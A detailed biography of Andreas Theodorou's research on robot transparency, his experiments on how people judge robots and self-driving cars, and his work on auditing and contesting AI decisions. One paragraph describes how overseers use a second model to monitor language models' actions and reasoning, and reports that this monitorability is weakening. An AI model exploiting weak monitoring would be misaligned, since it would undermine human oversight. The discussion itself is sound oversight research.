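# Andreas Theodorou: a professional biography

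## Training at Surrey and Bath, and a tool that shows how a robot decides (2011 to 2017)

Andreas Theodorou is a computer scientist who works on making robots and other AI systems understandable to the people around them, and on keeping people accountable for what those systems do. His work is of interest mainly because he turned transparency, a term that recurs in codes of AI ethics, into software anyone could look at, and then tested whether looking at it helped.

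Theodorou studied computing and information technology at the University of Surrey from September 2011 to June 2015 and finished with first-class honours, in the top 1% of his degree, according to his *Short CV*. During his studies he also worked for a little over a year as a student Java developer at the firm IDBS. In September 2015 he began a doctorate in computer science at the University of Bath under Joanna Bryson, who had spent years on methods for designing intelligent agents. The university's record of his thesis, *AI Governance Through a Transparency Lens*, lists Bryson and Stephen Payne as supervisors and dates the award to June 2019.

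He taught for much of the doctorate, first as a tutor from his first term, then as head tutor leading a team from January 2016 to November 2017, and finally as a part-time teaching fellow until March 2018. In the last three months of 2016 he was a visiting scholar at the Georgia Institute of Technology in the United States. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public research funder, supported his work with a grant, as Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson note in *Improving Robot Transparency* (2017). The EPSRC had also published the rule from which he took his subject.

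### A rule without a method

In September 2010 the EPSRC and its sister council for the arts and humanities brought together engineers, lawyers, social scientists and artists to discuss robots in everyday life. The group, which included Bryson, wrote five rules that went online in 2011. Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017) later published them in a journal as *Principles of robotics*. The rules apply to the people who design, sell and use robots, because the group held that a robot is a tool and can never be the responsible party. Under rule four, robots must not have deceptive designs that exploit vulnerable users, and "their machine nature should be transparent".

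The group was concerned about a fairly specific abuse, in which someone grows attached to a robot pet and the manufacturer then announces that the pet has needs, which cost money. They therefore wanted anyone who deals with a robot to be able to find out what it really is. Boden and colleagues said that this rule had been the hardest to word and that putting it into practice would need more thought. They suggested visible bar codes and a public register of what each robot does, but neither would help someone understand why the robot in front of them had just turned round.

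A person who has to guess what a robot is doing is likely to guess wrong. In *Robot Transparency, Trust and Utility* (2016), Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson cited a 2006 study of a hospital in the United States where nurses kept asking whether the robots were supposed to be doing this, or whether they themselves had made a mistake. Some mistook correct behaviour for a fault. The three researchers argued that people who know little about robots fall back on science fiction or on an old habit of assuming that whatever moves has motives like their own. Specialists have trouble too, because the more complex a robot's reasoning becomes, the less its designer can diagnose from watching it. When the Bath researchers later asked members of the public what a small wheeled-and-tracked robot was doing, many credited it with aims and abilities far more complex than it had.

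Errors of this kind can do harm. In *Why is my robot behaving like that?*, Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson (2016) imagined a robot that looks after elderly patients. A patient who fears the robot may refuse it and miss treatment, while one who trusts it too much may keep relying on it after it has broken down. Both patients lack a sound mental model, meaning a working idea of what the machine is, what it can do and why it acts.

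### How the robot chooses what to do

Theodorou deserves only part of the credit for the system he used for this problem, which had three authors. Bryson supplied the design method. *Intelligence by Design* (Bryson, 2001), her doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set out Behaviour Oriented Design, in which a programmer divides an agent into modules that perform different tasks, then writes a plan that determines which module takes priority when they conflict. Her format for these plans is called POSH.

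Rob Wortham, another of Bryson's doctoral students, who had earlier founded a travel software company, built the robot and its controller. The robot, R5, is a cheap tracked vehicle with a moving head. Wortham's thesis, *Using Other Minds*, describes it as his own design. The controller is the Instinct planner, a descendant of POSH that Wortham wrote to fit on a hobbyist's circuit board with eight kilobytes of working memory. Theodorou contributed ABOD3, the software that displays the plan and highlights whatever is running.

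Instinct handles action selection, the process by which an agent decides what to do next. Early mobile robots sensed the world, built an internal model of it and computed a plan before moving, by which time the world might have changed. A reactive plan avoids this delay because a person has written it in advance. It is a prioritised set of behaviours that the planner repeatedly checks against the robot's sensors, generally eight times a second in the R5 experiments, as Wortham, Gaudl and Bryson report in *Instinct* (2019). "Reactive" refers to this speed, and the robot still pursues its own goals rather than only responding to events.

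The drives, at the top of the plan, are roughly the robot's possible goals. Each has a priority and a trigger, a condition that the sensor readings must meet. On every cycle the planner selects the highest-priority drive whose trigger is met, and only that drive is active. The means of carrying out a drive are below it in the plan. Theodorou (2017), in *ABOD3*, distinguishes competences, which are small sets of steps with their own priorities and triggers, from action patterns, which run a fixed sequence straight through. Single actions, such as stopping the motors, are at the bottom. An action that takes longer than one cycle reports that it is still in progress, so the planner can check for anything more urgent.

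R5's job was to search a space for people, as a robot might after a building collapse. Wortham's plan for it had six drives:

| Drive | Trigger | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep | An obstacle is close by, and enough time has passed | Shuts down for a fixed interval to save its battery |
| Protect Motors | The motors draw too much current | Stops, signals for help and waits |
| Moving So Look | The robot is moving but its head is not scanning | Scans ahead for obstacles |
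| Detect Human | Something warm is near, and the robot has moved on from its last find | Moves and flashes coloured lights so that a person will walk in front of it |
| Emergency Avoid | Infrared sensors at the corners pick up a nearby object | Backs away and turns towards the clearer side |
| Roam | The robot is not asleep | Explores, steering around what its ultrasonic sensor finds ahead |

The order runs from highest priority to lowest, except that Sleep's priority starts very low and rises steadily until the robot has slept. Sleep can take over only near an obstacle, so that R5 does not stop in the middle of the floor, where someone could trip over it.

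### From sensor reading to screen

As Instinct works through the plan, it can report that an element has started, succeeded, failed or hit an error, or is still in progress. It also reports sensor checks. R5 sends these messages over WiFi as text, each with a timestamp in milliseconds. A program on a laptop replaces the planner's internal numbers with readable names and saves the result. ABOD3 can take this trace live, or replay it later in sync with a video of the robot.

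The tool shows the plan as a branching diagram. An element flashes when the planner calls it, and glows more brightly the more often the planner has called it recently. When the planner stops calling it, the element fades to its resting colour over a period the user sets, so a viewer can see what the robot is doing and what it was doing a moment ago. The user can collapse the lower branches. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson showed little more than the six drives in a video they made for the public.

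Suppose R5 is crossing its pen early in a run, and the box labelled Roam is glowing on the laptop. The robot drifts towards a bucket, and infrared light bounces off the bucket into a sensor at the robot's front corner. On the next cycle, within about an eighth of a second, the planner compares the drives with the sensor readings. Sleep has not yet built up any priority, the motor current is normal, the head is already scanning and nothing nearby is warm. Emergency Avoid has now been triggered and outranks Roam, so it takes over. R5 reverses a short way, compares the two sides and turns towards the emptier one. Meanwhile, the planner's messages reach the laptop, where the Emergency Avoid box lights up and the Roam box begins to dim. Once the manoeuvre is over and the corner sensors are clear, Roam brightens again. Someone watching only the robot might conclude that it disliked the bucket or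 had finished examining it.

The trace first helped R5's makers debug the robot. R5 occasionally ran into obstacles it should have avoided, and nobody could reproduce the fault at will. Wortham and colleagues watched the robot and the trace together and quickly found the cause, a bad interaction between two drives. Debugging had been slow with ABODE, the plan editor Bryson's group already used, because a designer had to save the plan, load it into the planner, run the agent, read through log files and then go back to the editor. Bryson's web page *Behavior Oriented Design (BOD)*, last revised in 2013, already mentioned support for debugging agents in real time. Theodorou discarded ABODE and wrote a new program in Java, so that a designer could edit a plan and watch it run in the same window.

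### What should count as transparency

Theodorou needed a definition of transparency as well as a tool, because researchers were using the word to mean different things. He, Wortham and Bryson offered one in April 2016 at a workshop in Sheffield for the fifth anniversary of the Principles of Robotics. They revised it a year later in *Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots* (Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson, 2017).

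The Principles treated transparency as the absence of deception, so a manual posted online might satisfy them. Theodorou and colleagues objected that users would then have to find the manual, read it and understand it, and that some would manage none of these. Bryson, one of those colleagues, had helped to write the Principles and was now calling for a stricter standard.

Other researchers equated transparency with reports of reliability. In a 2003 experiment, people who were told when an automated aid was prone to err learned when to rely on it. The Bath group accepted this finding but thought the definition of transparency too narrow. In other studies, the robot raised an alarm whenever it detected that its own behaviour was abnormal. The group objected more strongly to this approach, because nothing guarantees that a malfunctioning robot will recognise its malfunction, so the alarm may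 amount to a second black box (a system whose inner workings nobody can see) added to the first. The group conceded in its 2017 paper that the alarm has some value, since a machine can often detect that something is wrong without identifying what. But such alarms, like reliability warnings, cover only exceptional moments, and the nurses in the hospital were puzzled by robots that were working normally.

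The definition therefore covers ordinary operation. A user should be able to ask at any time for an accurate and understandable account of the robot's capabilities, its goals and its progress towards them, what it senses, how reliable it is, and anything unexpected that has happened. The 2016 paper called this an "always-on" mechanism, and the 2017 paper called it "always-available". The second term seems better, given how much Theodorou and his co-authors worried about overloading people with information. A reactive plan can generate thousands of calls a minute, and the 2017 paper proposes that an engineer and a patient should see different amounts of this information.

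Transparency has drawbacks, some of which the researchers raised themselves. If a user can retrieve a robot's data, so can a thief, a company or a government. A robot companion might also comfort people less once they can see how it works, and in 2016 Wortham and colleagues left open whether a robot can be both transparent and emotionally engaging.

ABOD3 meets much of this definition. It shows behaviour, sensor information and progress towards goals, but the published descriptions mention no estimate of reliability. It also relies on names that the designer chose. The box marked Detect Human lights up when the robot finds something warm near an obstacle, which could be a dog. The display shows which behaviour the robot has chosen, but not any complicated processing inside a module. Even so, in the group's experiments, viewers who saw the display described R5 more accurately than viewers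 who did not.

ABOD3's main limit is that it needs a written plan to display. It can show why R5 turned away from the bucket because Wortham had already written the reason into the plan, as a drive with a name, a rank and a trigger, and the plan stays essentially fixed while the robot runs. A large language model acquires its behaviour by training on vast amounts of text and has no such plan. Overseers typically use another model to read its actions and the reasoning text it produces. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, a December 2026 report from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes tests which indicate that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening.

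## Experiments on how people judge robots and self-driving cars (2017 to 2019)

With R5 and ABOD3, the Bath group could test Theodorou's main assumption, that people who can see how a machine decides will understand it better. Wortham and colleagues ran the test twice for their 2017 paper, first with an online video and then with the robot itself. They were interested in people who encounter a robot unexpectedly, so they gave participants no training and did not explain the display.

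### Watching R5 with and without the display

For the video version, 45 people answered questions about their age, education and experience with computers, and the researchers used the answers to form two similar groups. Both groups watched about five minutes of R5 moving around a pen with a researcher. One group also saw the ABOD3 display, synchronised with the robot's movements. The second version ran for three days at At-Bristol, a science centre, where 55 adults watched R5 for at least three minutes. A large monitor at the front of the pen showed the live plan during some periods and was off during others.

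To measure people's mental models, the researchers asked them to write down what the robot's task was, why its lights flashed and what the person in the pen was doing. One researcher gave each answer zero, one or two points, without knowing which group it came from. Participants also rated the robot's intelligence and said whether it was thinking.

| Measure | Video only (22 people) | Video and display (23) | Robot only (28) | Robot and display (27) |
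|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of description, out of 6 | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said they understood the robot's objective | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |
| Said the robot was thinking | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Intelligence, from 1 to 5 | 2.64 | 2.74 | 2.96 | 3.15 |

The display nearly doubled the accuracy score in both versions (p = 0.0065 for the video and p = 0.0013 for the live robot). A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the display had no effect, and researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as significant. A related paper, *Robot transparency* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2017), also reported a significant improvement when the robot gave its account aloud.

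The display's labels probably explain part of the gain, because seeing a box marked Detect Human light up helps a viewer answer the question about the robot's task. But people did not simply copy the labels. The video questionnaire also asked why the robot stopped every so often, and only one person in the display group mentioned sleep, even though the Sleep box lit up each time R5 shut down. The researchers decided that this question was ambiguous and left it out of the video scores. They reworded it for the science centre and counted it there, but still described the total as out of six, so the two sets of scores may not be strictly comparable.

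Even with the display, people scored a little over half marks on average, and their scores varied more than those of people without it. The display seems to have helped some viewers a lot and others hardly at all. One participant with a technical degree thought R5 was making a 3D map and might throw something into the bucket.

People also judged their own understanding poorly. Among those who saw only the video, 68% said they understood the robot's objective, but the group averaged less than a third of the available marks. At the science centre, the display improved accuracy and raised confidence to 89%. The published averages cannot rule out the possibility that the display made some people more confident in a wrong answer.

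The display had no significant effect on how intelligent R5 seemed. In the video version, people who saw the display were more likely to say that the robot was thinking, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. They suggested that people assume getting around a room is easy and were surprised by the number of steps on the screen. The result was borderline (p = 0.050) and did not recur at the science centre, so it may well have been chance.

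The video produced little emotion in either group. At the science centre, twelve people with the display said they felt happy and ten said they felt excited, compared with five for each emotion without it. Curiosity was the most common answer, given by 23 people in each group. The overall difference in emotion fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06), but it gives some support to the researchers' earlier hope that a transparent robot could still be engaging.

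Both samples had weaknesses. The 45 people in the video study were new to robots, but 41 of them had a degree, so they were not a good cross-section of the public. At the science centre, visitors were grouped by when they arrived, and those who saw the display were on average eight years younger than those who did not. Still, accuracy improved by almost the same amount in both settings, and this is the best-supported finding in Theodorou's experimental work.

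### The same plan on a phone

ABOD3 needs a computer and screen, which a person who meets a robot in a corridor will not have. Alexandros Rotsidis, an engineering doctoral student at Bath, worked on a phone version during his master's year, according to the Centre for Digital Entertainment's *Alexandros Rotsidis Masters thesis published* (2019). The app, ABOD3-AR, uses augmented reality to draw graphics over the live picture from the phone's camera. The user marks the robot on the screen with a yellow rectangle. The app follows the robot and draws its drives beside it, lighting them up as they run. Tapping a drive opens the steps below it.

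Rotsidis, Theodorou and colleagues (2019) tested the app in *Improving Robot Transparency*, which has the same main title as the 2017 study. Over five days, 45 people each watched R5 in a pen for at least three minutes, 22 with the app and 23 without. Most had no background in science or engineering. They rated the robot from 1 to 5 on the Godspeed questionnaire, a standard set of scales between pairs of opposite words.

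People with the app rated R5 as more alive (3.27 against 2.39), more lively (4.14 against 3.30) and friendlier (3.77 against 3.17). The researchers argue convincingly that R5 seemed livelier because the app shows that it keeps choosing what to do even when it is standing still.

Some of the printed statistics contradict one another. For example, the test statistic for "alive" does not match its p-value of 0.01, although recalculating from the printed averages gives about the same p-value. The researchers compared the groups on at least eleven scales, and with that many comparisons, one result like the one for friendliness (p = 0.041) could easily be luck.

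The two R5 papers had similar results for intelligence, which people in the phone study rated almost the same with the app (3.14) as without it (3.17). About half of each group in the phone study said that the robot was thinking, a result that matches the science centre experiment but not the video one. Understanding was the main question, but it is harder to compare across the papers because Rotsidis and colleagues printed only a selection of answers and no scores. They had asked people to describe what R5 was doing, and concluded that the app helped. The printed answers look better with the app. One user wrote that the robot was exploring and trying to detect humans, while someone without the app wrote "Processing Data".

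It is also unclear whether the app made R5 seem more or less like a person. Several people without the app called the robot "he" and none of its users did, but the users rated R5 as more alive. In his thesis, Theodorou wrote that people with access to transparency information saw robots as less humanlike, which fits the pronouns better than the ratings. Perhaps people can find a machine lively without taking it for a person.

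### A crash seen from the passenger seat

Nothing R5 did could hurt anyone, so to study how people judge a machine whose choice kills someone, Theodorou worked with Holly Wilson, a doctoral student at Bath, on a virtual-reality driving simulator. They took the idea from an online survey in which Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018, *The Moral Machine experiment*) collected 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories about dilemmas that self-driving cars might face, such as which of two people to spare.

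In *Slam the Brakes*, Wilson and Theodorou (2019) made participants passengers in a car that acted on such preferences. Each person went through ten crashes in which the car, not the participant, chose which of two pedestrians on a crossing to hit, based on occupation, body size and gender. The researchers falsely told one group that a human was driving. They told a second group that the car was autonomous and explained nothing further. They told a third group that the car was autonomous and, after each crash, which characteristics had decided it.

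The groups were small, with between 15 and 18 people answering each question. Theodorou, in *Responsible AI with Black, White, and Glass Boxes*, a lecture, gave the results that reached significance. These are the clearest of them, and a higher number means more of the quality:

| Quality | Groups compared | Average ratings | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanlike | "Human" driver and unexplained car | 3.2 and 2.1 | 0.001 |
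| Humanlike | Unexplained car and explained car | 2.1 and 1.5 | 0.04 |
| Conscious | Unexplained car and explained car | 2.75 and 1.33 | 0.001 |
| Predictable | "Human" driver and explained car | 3.06 and 4.0 | 0.04 |
| Blame | "Human" driver and explained car | 2.07 and 3.0 | 0.02 |

The explanation made the car seem more like a machine, as Theodorou wanted transparency to do. He reported that people blamed the supposed human least, the unexplained car more and the explained car most, and he connected this with earlier research in which people forgave human errors more readily than machine errors. However, his list of significant results contains no difference in blame between the two autonomous cars, so the evidence that transparency itself increased blame is weak.

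Passengers may also have blamed the explained car because they learned that it had picked someone to hit based on their job, weight or gender, and many people would blame any driver who did that. Theodorou thought this discovery led to the harsher judgements. A fourth group, with a supposed human driver who gave the same reasons, could have separated anger at machines from anger at the reasons.

The results for moral culpability, meaning how far the driver or car deserved to answer for the crash, are unusable as they stand because the lecture gives the human driver an average of 3.37 on one slide and 2.07 on another. The explained car scored 3.05, so the human is more culpable than the car by the first figure and less culpable by the second. The results on intention also conflict. *Perceptions of moral dilemmas in a virtual reality car simulation*, a 2018 conference abstract on the simulator,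 reports that the explanation made the car's act seem less intentional, but the lecture's results, if its scale is labelled correctly, indicate that the act seemed more intentional.

Participants' comments on the experience may matter more than these ratings. The idea of choosing victims by social value distressed them, and most said they would rather the car chose at random. The 2018 abstract therefore advised companies not to take crowd-sourced preferences "at face value" and to look at how researchers had collected them. In his thesis, Theodorou gave the same warning about text-based surveys of moral dilemmas, where a person might click on a preference at home but be appalled to sit in a car that acts on it.

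The abstract attributed the disagreement with earlier research to virtual reality, which it linked to emotional rather than rational decisions. The wording of the survey question may explain just as much. Many studies of these dilemmas force participants to pick a victim, as Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues noted in *How does the method change what we measure?* (2019). Someone who thinks that gender should be irrelevant has no way to say so. *Life and death decisions* (2020), a response to the Moral Machine by psychologists at the University of North Carolina, reported that when people could say so, 92.6% wanted self-driving cars to ignore gender, 88.8% to ignore fitness and 84.7% to ignore social status. Opinion was more divided on lawbreaking, where 53.1% preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. These people objected to much the same thing as Wilson and Theodorou's passengers without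 having experienced a virtual crash, which supports the warning in the abstract but weakens its explanation that virtual reality was responsible.

### The thesis and the moral status of machines

Theodorou's 2019 thesis brought together the software, the experiments and an argument about what people owe machines and who should be responsible for them. It also included early evidence that students on an AI course understood their own programs better when they used ABOD3.

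Theodorou argued against granting AI systems the status of either moral agents or moral patients. A moral agent, such as a competent adult, can be responsible for what it does. A moral patient is something that others can wrong, even if, like a baby, it isn't responsible for its actions.

As part of his case, he blamed people's temptation to grant it on developers who deliberately give machines humanlike features to deceive users, and on popular stories about an all-powerful AI. If a robot seems like "someone" because of its voice or face, that impression is poor evidence of what the robot is. The R5 studies fit this argument, since people invented purposes for a robot that had six simple drives.

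Theodorou also discussed accountability in his lecture, saying "We are moral agents, never the machines" and describing a chain of responsibility among the people involved with a system. He said the threat of legal liability gives organisations a reason to show that they have taken care. That reason would be weaker if companies could blame their machines. Participants in the crash study readily blamed the car, which suggests that people would accept such an excuse fairly easily.

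His demand for transparency follows from this. Theodorou argued that building a system as a black box compromises its safety and makes it hard to assign moral and legal responsibility fairly after an accident. He therefore wanted designers to plan for transparency from the start and policy to require it, and he also promoted it in his work on technical standards. He did not expect everyone to understand everything. Rotsidis and colleagues wrote that requiring full comprehension would severely limit what people could build, and that the aim should be to provide enough information to keep humans accountable.

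The most serious objection to his position on moral status concerns machines that do not yet exist. *What do we owe to intelligent robots?*, a philosophy paper, argues that people will be obliged to give robots moral rights once robots become full ethical agents, able to reason and decide about right and wrong. The fact that today's robots deceive people does not answer this objection, because a misleading face is a reason to distrust first impressions but does not show that no machine will ever have these abilities.

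Theodorou's argument from accountability partly answers the objection. He argues that people build machines and put them to use, and should not escape responsibility by calling a machine an agent, however well it reasons. But the objection is about protecting machines, which is a separate question from blame. The law forbids cruelty to dogs and still holds owners responsible for bites, so a society could in principle protect a robot without excusing its manufacturer. Theodorou's case is therefore strong against letting present-day machines carry responsibility, but weaker as a claim that no machine could ever be owed anything. Experiments on how people perceive machines cannot establish that broader claim, because it depends on what machines can become.

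### Understanding a robot and trusting it

Theodorou also claimed in the thesis that people used ABOD3 and its phone version to adjust their trust. Researchers call trust calibrated when it matches what a system can do, so that people rely on the system only where it works well. Better understanding should help people calibrate their trust, but it does not guarantee that they will. Wortham and Theodorou had found in their 2017 literature review that the relation between transparency and trust was complex and depended on the robot's purpose.

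The main evidence on trust comes from one question in the phone study. When asked whether they would trust a robot like R5 at home, 17 of 20 people with the app said yes, compared with 11 of 20 without it. Rotsidis and colleagues reported this difference as significant (p = 0.038). Fisher's exact test, which suits samples this small, gives a p-value of about 0.08 for the same answers, so the difference is suggestive at best. Almost everyone in both groups said they would feel safe putting a hand in front of the robot.

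The researchers guessed that the app had eased worries about privacy, because its users could see that R5 had no equipment for recording sound or pictures. Yet one app user they quoted thought the robot was "Occasionally taking pictures", so this explanation cannot account for any trust that person had in R5 at home.

People can also trust a machine more without trusting it at the right times. To measure how well trust is calibrated, researchers need to use a machine that sometimes fails and see whether people stop relying on it when they should. The 2003 experiment on automated aids, which the Bath group had cited when it defined transparency, studied this kind of reliance, but none of Theodorou's three experiments did. R5's observers had no task that depended on the robot, and the passengers in the simulator could not take over the driving.

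It is also unclear how far the results apply beyond R5, a small, slow vehicle with visible wires that people watched for a few minutes. Rotsidis and colleagues planned to repeat their work with Pepper, a humanoid robot, because they believed that a human shape always deceives people at some level. Bryson's website lists a 2024 pilot study, *Effects of Transparency in Humanoid Robots*. The phone approach has some independent support from a later study, described in NYU Tandon's *Seeing Through a Robot's Eyes*, in which a phone overlay of a robot's goals, routes and safety zones made people significantly better at anticipating its behaviour and spotting hazards. These skills are closer to practical use than a written description of what a robot is doing, though people can predict a robot's next move and still misjudge its reliability.

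R5's makers admitted that its heat-based method of detecting people was not particularly accurate. Someone who understood this might be happy to have R5 move around their living room but refuse to rely on it to find survivors in a collapsed building. Answers to a yes-or-no question about trusting the robot at home cannot show whether the app's users made this distinction.

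## Umeå, where he worked on checking and contesting AI decisions (2019 to 2023)

Theodorou moved to Umeå University in northern Sweden in January 2019, a few months before he completed his doctorate. He joined the group of Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI who had been a member of the European Union's expert group on AI, according to the Swedish research network ELLIIT. Responsible AI is the view that people and institutions must answer for how they design, use and govern AI. According to his CV, Theodorou started as a research engineer, then became a postdoctoral researcher in June 2019 and a research fellow in April 2021. Dignum mentored him in the first two posts. As a research fellow he could lead the supervision of doctoral students, and in 2022 he became Leila Methnani's main supervisor.

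ABOD3 could only display a plan that someone had written, and many systems that help decide who gets a loan or a welfare benefit have no such plan. At Umeå, Theodorou moved from showing how a machine decides to checking whether its decisions are acceptable.

*Governance by Glass-Box* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2019) gave the reasons for this change. Some algorithms are too hard to explain, and some companies would have to reveal trade secrets or personal data to explain theirs. Large organisations are often just as opaque, yet society holds them to account through audits, contracts and monitoring, without needing to know what anyone is thinking. The group proposed treating AI the same way.

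### A glass box around a black box

The glass box is a layer of explicit requirements that people place around a black box to test its inputs and outputs. In what the group called the interpretation stage, designers and the people affected turn a value, such as fairness, into norms, and then turn the norms into requirements that a computer can check. They record each step as a statement that one thing counts as another in a given context. Then, in the observation stage, someone tests the system against the requirements by mathematical proof, simulation or monitoring in use.

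The paper's main example is a bank that uses AI to decide on mortgages and wants the decisions to be fair. Fairness could mean a reasonable deal between the bank and the customer, equal treatment of similar customers, or a policy that does not change overnight. One possible norm for a reasonable deal is that the bank should grant a mortgage if the customer can afford it, meaning the repayments would take less than 30% of their expected income. The matching requirement is that the system must not refuse an application that meets this condition.

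Suppose a customer expects to earn $3,000 a month and applies for a mortgage that would cost $840 a month, or 28% of her income. If the system refuses, a monitor with access only to the application and the answer can flag a breach, even if the system is a neural network that nobody can interpret. If the repayments were $1,050, or 35%, the monitor would accept either answer, because the norm forbids refusing loans below the threshold but doesn't forbid granting them above it.

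The monitor cannot show the customer why the system refused her, so it offers a much weaker kind of transparency than the one Theodorou had defined at Bath. The group described compliance checking as a minimum level.

A system can also pass every test and still be unfair if the norms behind the tests are badly chosen. The 30% norm does not specify which income to count. If the bank uses expected income over ten years, it favours people with permanent jobs over those on short contracts. If it uses current income, it may lend to a couple who are expecting a child and plan to work part-time. In the paper's example, this cuts their income to 75% of its present level, so repayments rise from 28% to 37% of their income. Asking about their plans would intrude on their privacy, so the group suggested, as a compromise, that customers tell the bank only what they already tell the tax agency.

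Another of the paper's norms has a flaw that its authors did not mention. To treat similar customers alike, the bank might give the same answer to people in the same five-year age bracket whose monthly incomes differ by at most $100 and whose loans differ by at most $5,000. If the bank applied this rule strictly, someone earning $3,000 would have to get the same answer as someone earning $3,090, who would have to get the same answer as someone earning $3,180. With enough customers in between, the bank would have to give the same answer to people earning $3,000 and $10,000.

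Aler Tubella and colleagues did not claim that these were the best norms, and they discussed how a glass box can be too strict or too loose. A rule capping mortgage interest at one and a half times the central bank's rate works in ordinary years, but would force the lender to charge no interest if that rate fell to zero. A rule that adds two percentage points to the central bank's rate might do little for fairness.

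According to the paper's abstract, a system within the box is guaranteed to adhere to the value. This claim is too strong, since the guarantee covers only the bank's interpretation of the value. The more convincing benefit is that the bank has to write its interpretation down, so a customer or regulator can object to the 30% line or the definition of income. The paper is a sketch, however, and leaves building a glass box to later work.

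### Challenging a decision

A glass box helps an organisation check its own system, but a customer who has been refused needs a way to make the organisation do so. Contestability means that a person affected by an automated decision can challenge it and have someone examine it. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to contest decisions that a machine has made alone and that significantly affect them, but the law does not set out a procedure.

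In *Contestable Black Boxes*, Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues (2020) argued that explanations alone are not enough, because someone who knows how a system reached its decision must still work out whether the decision broke a rule. They proposed that every contestable system should come with a compliance contract, a formal statement of the rules it must follow. Lawyers and programmers would list the laws that apply, turn them into norms precise enough to compute, and write these in a formal language. They would discuss the results with colleagues and, where possible, with users and regulators. A complaint would then trigger a check of the decision against the contract.

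Their example was a dispute over air fares. When Air Berlin went bankrupt, its competitor Lufthansa's pricing algorithm raised fares by up to 30%, and customers complained that Lufthansa was abusing its position. Lufthansa first replied that the algorithm had acted autonomously. The German competition authority cleared Lufthansa but did not accept that excuse. Its response was consistent with Theodorou's view that companies should not be able to blame their machines.

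Airlines sell seats in tiers, cheapest first. Lufthansa had shown that its cheaper tiers were filling up and that the price range of each tier was comparable with earlier years. Aler Tubella and colleagues turned these points into two norms. The airline must sell out a cheaper tier before opening a more expensive one, and the price range of a tier may not differ by more than 30% from the average for the same route and day over the previous five years. To check a disputed fare, an investigator would need a record of when each tier sold out and what it cost. If the algorithm learns from new data, the company must also keep the version that set the fare.

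The group recognised that such records could conflict with privacy, and expected the approach to work best where the law is clear and concerns the system's own behaviour. They also suggested that companies might save money by checking only the decisions that people contest. However, people will not contest a decision if they do not suspect a breach. An airline passenger, for example, cannot easily see whether cheaper seats were still available.

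The bigger weakness is that the organisation writes its own contract. If a regulator approves the contract, the organisation can dismiss a complaint by showing that it followed the norms. For example, if fares had been close to their five-year average before the bankruptcy, a 30% rise would have been just within the 30% limit on fares, and the customers who complained would have had no case.

*Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) partly fixed this. Theodorou, by then in Barcelona, was one of the six authors. They distinguished explaining a decision from justifying it. A bank might explain that it refused a loan because of the applicant's age, but that is not a justification under anti-discrimination law. The bank would have to show that the refusal followed from a legitimate policy, such as a rule that borrowers must finish repaying before they retire.

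The new proposal treats a challenge as a structured argument between the affected person and a representative of the institution. For example, a bank might refuse someone a youth loan because he is over 18. He could reply that he is unemployed and under 25, and if the bank's rules make an exception for such people, his argument defeats the bank's. The bank can then dispute his age with an identity card that shows he is 26. Arguments from such evidence generally rank highest and bare assertions lowest. If he cannot show that the card is wrong or that the system misread it, he has no stronger argument and the refusal stands.

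The applicant may also argue that the bank chose the wrong norm or turned it into the wrong test. The 2020 procedure did not clearly allow this kind of argument. A passenger could therefore object to the 30% limit itself. The institution would still have to list the kinds of argument it admits, though Dignum and colleagues suggested that people might contest that list too.

Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues had already argued in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (2024) that formal methods of this kind suit the task. It is less clear that they suit the people who have to use them. *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (2025) reports that people affected by automated decisions wanted other people to help them understand and challenge the decisions, and wanted to know who was responsible. A formal dialogue might meet the last need, since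 it names a representative who has to answer, but an applicant arguing alone against a bank would still be at a disadvantage.

Dignum and colleagues mention a prototype arbitrator that Loizos Michael, a co-author of both papers on contestability, had helped to build, but they present no trial with real complaints. Schmude, Pahr and colleagues designed an interface to help social counsellors challenge a system for detecting welfare fraud. In *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop* (2026), they wrote that empirical research in the field had still paid too little attention to how people would use such tools.

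### From a method to a product

The glass box required experts to interpret the values afresh for every new system, and two teams could reach different results. In *Let it RAIN for Social Good*, Brännström, Theodorou and Dignum (2022) tried to make that work reusable. RAIN (Responsible AI Norms) is a framework for assessing AI systems that also covers matters a monitor cannot measure, such as documentation and how an organisation is run.

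RAIN is built around a network of norms, each of which links a feature of a system to a value it could threaten and to the people who would be affected. For example, a device that sends personal data elsewhere for processing may threaten its users' privacy. An assessor records which features a system has, and RAIN then selects the norms that apply. Some norms lead to automatic tests and others to questions or requests for evidence.

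Brännström and colleagues imagined a public body that wants to buy a voice-controlled home system for elderly people. The assessor finds good safeguards around the stove and support for several languages. But the system also sends data outside the home for processing, only to collect marketing data, and it talks in a humanlike way to vulnerable people who may not understand what it is. It scores badly on privacy under the EU's guidelines for trustworthy AI, and the buyer rejects it. The developer now has the specific task of processing the recordings inside the home.

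The good safety score does not raise the category's score because RAIN gives each category the worst score of anything in it. Brännström and colleagues chose this rule to prevent "ethics washing", in which a company makes up for a serious failure by doing something less relevant well. The rule is effective, but it gives a system with one serious failure the same category score as a system with ten, so a buyer also needs to see the detailed results. Reusing the network is also risky, since any mistake in it would affect every assessment that relies on it.

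Umeå University announced that industrial partners and other organisations in the Nordic countries would test RAIN in a project due to end in December 2021. In July 2022, Brännström and colleagues still listed field testing as future work, so the evidence that RAIN is useful comes from a worked example rather than published results.

The same three researchers founded a company, VeRAI, and Theodorou became its chief executive in June 2021. It sold advice on the ethical, legal and social aspects of AI. *Another startup on the AI top list* (Wester, 2022) reported that VeRAI was one of 26 companies to qualify for a European list of AI start-ups. VeRAI was developing an assessment tool much like RAIN, and selected companies and public bodies were trying it out at an early stage. Theodorou said the aim was to remove obstacles such as cost and lack of expertise. He still listed himself as chief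 executive in 2023, but it is unclear whether the company is active today.

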